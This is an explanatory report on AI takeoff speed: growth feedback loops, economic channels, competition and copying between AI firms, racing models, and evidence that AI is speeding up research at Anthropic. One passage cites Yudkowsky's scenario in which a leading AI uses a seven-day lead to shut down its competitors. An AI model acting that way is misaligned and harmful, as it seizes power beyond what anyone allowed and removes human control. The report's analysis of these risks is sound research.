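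AI doing 5 per cent of chip research could be enough to make growth accelerate. Suppose r is 0.8 for software, so that software alone would fizzle out, and 7 for computing hardware, the estimate that Forethought cites. If σ between tasks is 1, each doubling of AI labour brings 0.8 doublings of software and 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 doublings of chip performance. Since AI labour depends on both, one doubling leads to 1.15 more, and growth accelerates once the new chips have replaced the old ones. These inputs are illustrative and aren't the ones in the simulation.

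The result is very different if tasks are complements. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 5 per cent of tasks can give chip research a one-time speed-up of at most 11 per cent. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks in fields such as chip-making, where much of the work is physical.

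Like other singularity dates, the six-year figure is a poor guide to speed, since very different paths through the standard feedback equation can reach infinity after exactly six years:

| Software growth at the start | Time to a 1,024-fold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.9 years | 5.3 years |
| Ten times faster | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The second path accelerates much less, but it starts so fast that this hardly matters. The early years of the curve are therefore important for judging takeoff speed from the simulation.

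### Adding up three channels

Cunningham and colleagues apply the network condition to a single AI system whose developer can buy more chips and data. Progress accelerates if

(a × d) ÷ β + y × (t + q) + a × y × (e + k) ÷ β > 1

where β is again the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The other letters are elasticities:

| Symbol | Effect of a 1 per cent rise in | On |
|---|---|---|
| a | algorithmic efficiency | capability |
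| d | capability | the pace of discovery |
| y | capability | revenue or output |
| t, q | training compute, training data | capability |
| e, k | experimental compute, inference compute | the pace of discovery |

The first term is the software loop. In the second, more capable AI earns money that pays for bigger training runs and more data, which can happen even if nobody finds a better algorithm. In the third, the money pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers. The sum is the percentage rise in capability that an initial 1 per cent rise causes once all three channels have taken effect. Cunningham and colleagues assume that stocks of chips and data eventually grow in proportion to income, and that neither the software loop's first part (1 − β) nor the second channel is strong enough to sustain acceleration alone.

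The wider loop can sustain a software loop that would otherwise fizzle out. Suppose, leaving data aside, that β is 0.5 and that a 1 per cent gain in either algorithms or training compute raises capability by 1 per cent. Suppose also that the elasticity of discovery is 0.4 with respect to capability, 0.4 with respect to inference compute and 0.2 with respect to experimental compute. The software term is then 0.8 and the sum is 0.8 + 2.2y. The sum exceeds 1 if y is above 0.09, so each doubling of capability has to raise income by only about 6.5 per cent.

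A successful AI company can easily meet that requirement, but it is less clear that a whole economy can. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers may reflect slow adoption more than what AI can do, but until the revenue arrives, investors would have to provide the money for chips.

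The response of output to capability could also shrink as AI improves. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might therefore add very little output, and y would fall towards zero until people or machines built more factories, vehicles and power stations.

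Nobody has estimated the whole sum. The two economic channels require five elasticities beyond those in the software loop, and Cunningham and colleagues list the calculation as future work. They focus on the software loop when assessing how strong the feedback is today, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Growth from ordinary work

AI could transform the economy without doing much research. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

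Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, likewise expect the main effect to come from AI replacing workers across the economy. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year, roughly ten times today's rate. Growth of 30 per cent a year would not be a hard takeoff, because output would take 2.6 years to double and 26 years to grow a thousandfold.

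Their first argument is that AI restores an old feedback loop, in which more output meant more people and so more ideas. By Davidson's calculations, the doubling time of world output fell from about 540 years in 1500 to 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Then richer families began having fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI can do people's work, more output can again pay for more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that r for the American economy is 0.32. A 1 per cent increase in all inputs then adds 0.32 per cent to output through research. Growth accelerates if the same increase also adds more than 0.68 per cent directly. Economists usually assume that it adds about 1 per cent, because a second identical factory should produce as much as the first.

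The second argument needs no research at all. AI workers and other machines produce output, and the economy invests part of that output in more of both. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 per cent if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, for which a common estimate is 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, chips and electricity for this come to about $15,000, and an investment share of 20 per cent is enough. Many rich countries have historically saved about that much.

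The result is very sensitive to the cost. With an investment share of 20 per cent, the same equations give:

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth in output per year |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $1,500 | 150% |

The top row is based on a higher estimate of the brain's computation, 10^16 operations a second, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices. They also leave out robots, although an industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 per cent. Many jobs need no robot, and prices should fall as production expands, but the example suggests that physical work could be much slower to automate than office work. Chips and machines also wear out and need replacing. If they lost 30 per cent of their value each year, the economy would have to invest 40 per cent of its output to grow by 30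 per cent.

The bottom row shows how a software loop could speed up the economic one, since a tenfold fall in the cost of an AI worker makes growth five times as fast. But the calculation assumes the economy can turn output into chips and machines at a constant cost. At 150 per cent growth, the economy would have to more than double its stock of factories, chips and power stations every year, which is hard to believe unless many construction problems are solved first.

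The third argument is that automation could cause a large one-time rise in output. With 90 per cent of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, the task model gives a hundredfold increase. Spread evenly over 17 years, that increase would still mean annual growth of more than 30 per cent. However, the hundredfold increase requires practically unlimited AI labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. They consider this the weakest of the three arguments.

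### Limits on physical expansion

The case for a soft takeoff rests largely on the time it takes to build things. Erdil and Besiroglu tested this by adding delays of a few years between investment and working machines, and found that growth fell only slightly. This suggests that construction delays don't rule out 30 per cent growth, but it doesn't show that the economic loop can drive a hard takeoff. If a data centre takes two years to build, revenue from a system released in January can't add to the stock of data centres by June.

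In a takeoff lasting months, the economic loop matters mainly through what companies have already built or ordered. Years of investment before the takeoff would give the first fully automated AI researchers more chips for thinking and experiments. In a takeoff lasting several years, new chips could also sustain progress after researchers had used up the best ideas for the old ones.

Building faster may not help if some inputs can't expand with the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu give land and energy as possible examples, and consider production bottlenecks one of the main reasons not to be confident that growth will be explosive. They object that critics who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. The objection is fair, because a limit on energy could stop growth after output had doubled or only after it had risen a thousandfold. The size of the constraint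 also matters for physical experiments. Waiting for a factory to produce a test chip slows the feedback between chip and software improvements, but AI might get more out of each test, and nobody has established how much more.

Money is another limit. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, the figure Davidson used in 2023. Spending that started at $100 billion and tripled every year would exceed that in a little over six years. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Halperin on how AI investment could "run out of GDP" if productivity doesn't rise quickly enough to support it. If that happened, the second and third channels would weaken, and software would have to improve with much slower growth in computing power.

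Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. These figures don't show how much computing power the industry lost, since developers may have built elsewhere. Restrictions on releasing AI models would also slow the loop by reducing the revenue available for the next round.

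Governments could go further by limiting large training runs or reserving certain jobs for people. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether, because the economic and military benefits of AI give countries strong reasons to break them, and better algorithms make restrictions on computing power harder to enforce. They compare regulating AI to controlling nuclear weapons, where agreements have slowed the spread without stopping it. They also cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and the government had abandoned the restrictions by the 1840s.

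Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds that growth will become explosive at some point this century. Rules that failed after ten years wouldn't change that estimate much, but they could spread AI's economic effects over a decade. Whether the rules also slowed the improvement of AI itself would depend on whether they covered AI companies' own research as well as their products.

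## Competition and the spread of advances between firms

Competition can change both how fast the AI field advances and how far one firm gets ahead of the others. A takeoff can be fast without a single winner, and a leading firm that keeps its advances secret could get far ahead even if the field is advancing very slowly.

Competition can either speed up or slow down the field as a whole. Suppose a laboratory splits into three rivals, each with a third of the staff and chips, and none of them shares its work. If λ is 0.5, each rival advances at 58 per cent of the original pace, because it has fewer resources and has to make every discovery for itself. To regain the original pace, each rival would need as many staff and chips as the original laboratory had, so the total would have to triple. Competition might well attract that much investment, but part of it would pay for making the same discoveries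 three times.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), about whether a single project could take off alone. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to make better ones, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

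Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak, because too little of the team's output improved its ability to do further work.

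Hanson also listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the rest. The margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if past wins help a firm win again. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors use the same standards, or if they need one another's products. Farming and industry spread with much less inequality between competitors than earlier transitions did, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

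Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble trading improvements. Two programs that are shown the same apple might store what they learn in incompatible forms, even if they run the same code, and the AI projects of 2008 had very different designs. A new program could usually learn from raw data more easily than it could import another program's knowledge. A project's improvements, and the further gains from reinvesting them, would therefore mostly stay within that project. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge, after which groups that can share improvements tend to beat loners who start from scratch.

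Hanson's forecast about standards has held up better. Most of today's language models use the transformer design, so a training method that works for one company has a good chance of working for another. But most leading companies keep their trained systems private, so sharing a design doesn't give rivals access to them.

By 2013, Yudkowsky respected Hanson's argument about standards but based his own view mainly on high returns to reinvestment. He contrasted laggards that could import advances with those that couldn't. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge. Chimpanzees couldn't import the genes behind better hominid brains, so they kept falling further behind. He also thought a firm's reasons for secrecy depend on the size of the advance. The owner of an ordinary innovation earns more by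 selling it to many customers, as a novelist does with a book, but selling makes no sense if the advance would let its owner overtake everyone before a rival could respond.

### Hoffman's condition

Ben Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that a lead compounds only if self-improvement is the fastest route to progress. Suppose a secretive laboratory improves its software by 5 per cent a month, while a firm that licenses advances from the rest of the industry improves by 8 per cent. The laboratory's gains compound, but after a year its software is 1.8 times as good as at the start, while the other firm's is 2.5 times as good. If leading projects license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading system once doing so is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely.

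In Hoffman's model, an AI can become more intelligent by improving its own software, which nobody else can supply, or by earning money to buy hardware. If 1 per cent more software helps as much as 1 per cent more hardware, the AI should put half its effort into each. If software helps three times as much, it should put three-quarters into software. These shares stay the same even if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the AI's work earns steadily more. So even a project with perfect secrecy would devote a lot of its effort to trade.

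The formula behind that result sets σ between software and hardware to 1 and assumes that the AI can turn money into hardware immediately. In a takeoff lasting months, new chips would arrive too late to help. Unless the project could rent existing chips, private software work might be its only fast way to advance, and Hoffman's condition would be easier to meet.

### Would slightly weaker systems come first?

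Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before the powerful AI itself, because the worse version is easier to build. If it would earn nearly as much, investors have a strong incentive to fund it as soon as it becomes possible. By the time anyone builds the best version, rivals already have systems almost as good, and those systems have transformed the economy. Competition therefore makes progress smoother and leaves the winner with only a small lead. Christiano isn't certain of this, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their later debate, reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

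The argument holds only if slightly worse systems are useful and investors know which approach to fund. The first condition would fail if there were a sharp threshold, with a system just below it nearly worthless and one just above it able to improve itself. The second would fail if almost everyone had dismissed the approach that turned out to work, because nobody would have built a slightly worse version of it. Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers added a neural network, which shows that a large gain can arrive suddenly even in a field with many contributors.

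Passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't produce a jump by itself. In Jones's equation, early growth is almost the same whether r is 0.99 or 1.01. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same in a model with a delay between generations, where acceleration just above the threshold is so weak that it looks like ordinary progress. A sudden lead would need a method that raised r, or the speed of research, by a large amount at once.

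### What a lead is worth

The same lag matters more when progress is faster. The table shows the ratio of the leader's software level to a follower's if both grow at the same constant rate.

| Growth in A per year | 7 days behind | 3 months behind | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.02 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 30-fold | 1.07 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.14 | 5.6 | 10 | 56 |

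A three-month lag hardly matters at recent growth rates, but it leaves the follower far behind when growth is 1,000-fold a year. For this reason, Ord warns that AI-driven research would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which a seven-day lead is enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors. That would require much faster growth than any in the table. For a seven-day lead to give even a tenfold advantage, A would have to double about every two days.

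If growth isn't constant, the leader's advantage changes over time. In the earlier illustration, β is 0.5 and automation initially makes research ten times as fast. If a rival automates its research three months after the leader, starting from the same software level, and neither learns from the other, the leader is 1.3 times ahead just before automating its own research.

| r | Leader's advantage when the rival automates | Leader's advantage when its own gain reaches 1,024-fold |
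|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25-fold | 80-fold |
| 1.0 | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.8 | 11-fold | 4.4-fold |

In every case, the rival follows the same path and stays three months behind. The leader's advantage widens if r is above 1 and shrinks if r is below 1, but most of it comes from the initial speed-up. A leader could therefore pull far ahead for several months even if its feedback loop was dying out.

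Copying limits how far one firm can get ahead of another. If a rival could reproduce every advance within a month, it would never be more than a month behind, and even at 1,000-fold growth a year the leader would be only 1.8 times ahead. A rival can also make up for worse software with more chips. If the leader's software is 5.6 times as efficient, it can run 5.6 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, so a rival would need 5.6 times as many chips to match it.

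### How far behind rivals are

The best evidence on lags comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models on its Capabilities Index by an average of 4 months since January 2026 (its earlier estimate was 3 months). Its *Open-weight models* page reports longer lags in some areas, with 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

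Open developers once took much longer to catch up with closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before an open model, Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

A short lag can still leave a large gap in capability. The average gap on Epoch AI's index is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This is partly because a lag usually measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's present level, and closed models have improved since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

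The lag of open models may also be a poor guide to the gap between the leading companies, which seems to be smaller. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored within about half a point of one another, and their release dates were eight weeks apart. The error range for each score spans about ten points, so the index can't show which model was best. The scores cover only released models, so a company that kept a much better system for its own research could be further ahead than any public comparison shows.

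Catching up appears to take fewer resources than leading. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148, against 150 for GPT-5, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it took about one-eleventh as much training compute. If software improved threefold a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. Copying might explain the rest of the difference, but Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The comparison also leaves out research costs. A follower that can see which approaches worked doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's failed experiments.

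### How advances spread, and what doesn't

Advances can spread when companies publish research, reuse one another's software or hire from the same pool of people. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds spying, hacking and leaks. It argues that even in a soft takeoff, a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, by hoarding its ideas for a few years or perhaps only months. But a company that won't sell its innovations loses revenue it could have reinvested, and rivals that do sell theirs may overtake it. Large companies can sometimes hold rivals back, though, for example by lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the market.

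What a firm gains from a rival's advance depends on how the advance spreads. An engineer who changes jobs can bring the idea behind a new training method, but not the trained model. Someone who steals the model gets a working system at once, but may not know how to build its successor. A company can also sell access to a model without revealing how it built the model, although rivals can then use it in their own research.

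Copying software doesn't give a rival more chips. If λ is 0.5, a firm with three times as many chips advances 1.7 times as fast as a rival with the same software, so it would pull ahead again each time the rival copied its algorithms. The algorithms may also help the smaller firm less, since Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some give their full benefit only in training runs too large for it to carry out.

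### Sharing can strengthen the loop

Burtsev models firms as a network. For each firm, he asks whether one extra improvement leads to more or less than one further improvement in the next round, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose an improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the firm that made it and 0.2 at each of two rivals. If all three firms keep their work secret, the effect shrinks over two rounds from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. If they share it, the effect grows from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21. So an industry can sustain its own acceleration even if none of its firms could do so alone, just as software and chip research can accelerate together.

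He compares three networks by how long they take to reach two chosen levels of capability, which stand for human-level AI and superintelligence.

| Network | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

Global competition reaches human level first because Burtsev gives it 20 per cent more research effort than the closed laboratories. The open ecosystem has 20 per cent less effort than the closed laboratories and a longer delay between generations, but it takes off fastest because advances spread so easily. The table shows that the environment with the most research effort need not have the fastest takeoff. It doesn't show that openness would speed up a real takeoff, because Burtsev chose all these inputs for illustration. All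 three takeoffs are soft by the definition used here.

### Racing and slowing down

Burtsev sets each network's research effort in advance, but real firms choose theirs partly by watching their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

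Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and safety advances at half the racing speed. If racing also carries a disaster risk of more than about 5 per cent a year, two firms that start level with safety both do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing. They may still race, because each might gain by racing while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low enough. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. When firms hold back, the leader at some point pauses until safety or its rival catches up, which also keeps its lead small.

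Hidden progress makes an informal truce harder to sustain. If a firm's advances stay invisible until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking the truce becomes more tempting. But the model has no recursive feedback, since its top speed is fixed and better AI never makes research faster. With feedback, the same few months of hidden work could produce a much larger lead, as the lag table suggests. Feedback could also make racing more dangerous, which would be a reason to hold back, and the model can't show which effect would be stronger.

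*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes feedback from AI progress to research productivity, which rises tenfold between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get from the first level to the second in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests. They move faster when competing because each laboratory wants to win the commercial prize and counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone.

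Gan took the 18 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how strongly the laboratories must care about winning to choose that speed. By Gan's equations, delaying the endpoint to 69 months requires an extreme rule that cuts the share of computing power going to capability research from 50 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Halving the share to 25 per cent delays the endpoint by only about four months, because the supply of chips keeps doubling every six months.

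If only one laboratory adopted the common rule, it would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly. Adding more laboratories gives each one a stronger reason to race. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

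Gan and Burtsev seem to disagree about openness. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research created, because that research would also advance its rivals' systems. In Burtsev's model, sharing speeds up takeoff because the firms never adjust their effort. Which effect is larger depends on how much firms would slow down once they had no lead to gain. Gan acknowledges that real publication is partial and late, and that foreign rivals could use the findings too.

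| Model | Does better AI speed up research? | Do advances spread between firms? | Can firms choose their pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtsev | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No | No | Yes, at any time |
| Gan | Yes | Only in the case of full publication | Yes, but only once |

Many earlier models of AI races have no feedback loop either. Fudenberg and Koh describe the models by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) as static games. Each firm makes a single decision, so there is no later round of research for better AI to speed up. None of the models in the table combines a feedback loop with partial leaks and firms that keep adjusting to one another. Economists could use such a model to test whether a firm that fell three months behind would race harder, copy more or give up. In older models of patent races, laggards sometimes get discouraged.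 If that happened in AI, a small early lead could end the competition that was expected to limit the lead.

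## Present strength of the feedback and the missing measurements

Most models of takeoff start from AI systems that can do all of AI research, and no such systems exist yet. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback today, while AI mostly assists human researchers, and found it below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But the least reliable input to their calculation comes from employees' guesses about their own productivity, and newer evidence from inside Anthropic shows faster progress than before.

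### Nine per cent against fifteen

The calculation follows one turn of the loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. With staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates if

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

Here, "point" means one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a unit of algorithmic progress is a 2.72-fold rise in A (one natural-log unit).

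The return to research, r, is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A triples every year, as the 2024 study of language models found. They assume that research effort also triples every year, because staff at leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown about that fast. So r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

For the last factor, they again use 6.5, the number of points gained per log unit of training compute, and assume that better algorithms raise the score just as much. Gundlach and colleagues' results on scale make that assumption doubtful.

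With those two numbers, the gain in research effort per point has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in A adds 0.62 points to the score. At the threshold of 15 per cent a point, that raises research effort by about 10 per cent, which is just enough for another 10 per cent rise in A.

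Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, so they estimate it from reported productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed programmers down. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, the 10 per cent rise in A leads to further rises of 5.5 per cent and then 3.1 per cent, and the feedback dies out.

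### How firm the comparison is

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely overestimated their gain, and note that labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of spending, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point. The estimate also combines figures for two different models, since staff were judging Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

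But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the return has risen recently. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first seven points brought no gain and the last nine brought all of the fourfold gain, the return over those nine was 15 per cent, right at the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the growth rate of A varies, using rates that researchers have proposed.

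| Yearly growth in A | Return to research | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | about 790-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.2-fold |

In the bottom row, the fourfold gain that staff reported would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if it applied to research as a whole. No reported gain is close to enough in the top row. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

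### What companies report about themselves

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 and found it weak evidence for similar reasons, including the small sample and the framing of the questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in METR's own survey estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

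Company records don't rely on self-assessment, but they measure code output and test performance rather than productivity itself. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test where Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

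The evidence on research judgement doesn't show that Claude has better research taste than Anthropic's staff. Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the human researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, but this was at 129 moments that Anthropic had picked because the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge (another copy of Claude) preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The trend from older to newer models is still informative.

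In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The rising share also doesn't show how much faster the research goes, since Claude may lead many small jobs while the overall speed depends on a few large ones.

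OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less and can't keep growing at that rate. The increase shows that OpenAI expects the agents to be worth the compute they use. This is better evidence than a poll, but it doesn't measure the agents' results.

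### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The newest and most independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress in one.

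METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

If METR is right, software progress has sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose software and computing power each supplied half of the earlier progress. If computing power's contribution stayed the same, a doubling of total progress means that software's contribution roughly tripled. In the earlier illustration with r at 1, the takeoff would still be soft, but tripling the starting speed would cut the time for a 1,024-fold gain in A from 6.3 years to 2.1.

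The finding is compatible with the September calibration. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved in a year when the company's staff and chips also grew, while the calibration concerns whether the pace would keep rising if staff and chips stopped growing. A company could double its pace by adopting useful assistants once, even with a feedback loop well below the threshold.

In informal polls, staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The calibration requires a twelvefold gain over 16 points. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest internal model is presumably further ahead, so the average gain is still below the required 15 per cent a point. The gain since Mythos 5 could be above that rate, because a doubling of productivity is enough if the newest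 model is less than four and a half points ahead.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. Staff could still be right despite the gap between 12 and 2. If labour supplies a third of research effort, making labour 12 times as productive raises the total only 2.3-fold.

The estimated doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate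 any later speed-up.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion, and readers can't check the reasoning.

Earlier signs of acceleration had other possible causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic's scores might have jumped in early 2026 because the company was catching up after a lag or had made an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's access to compute data makes the second explanation less likely. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Of the curves Epoch AI tried, two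 straight trend lines, the later one steeper, best predicted unseen results. That pattern fits a one-time speedup better than a feedback loop that keeps strengthening.

Successive estimates have been rising, partly because they include newer models. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the METR report, says the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold and the one for Haiku 5.5 about 1.7-fold. METR's estimate of 1.9-fold includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is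 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

Forecasters in a METR pilot study of August 2025 thought it unlikely that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent.

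### Measurements that companies could publish

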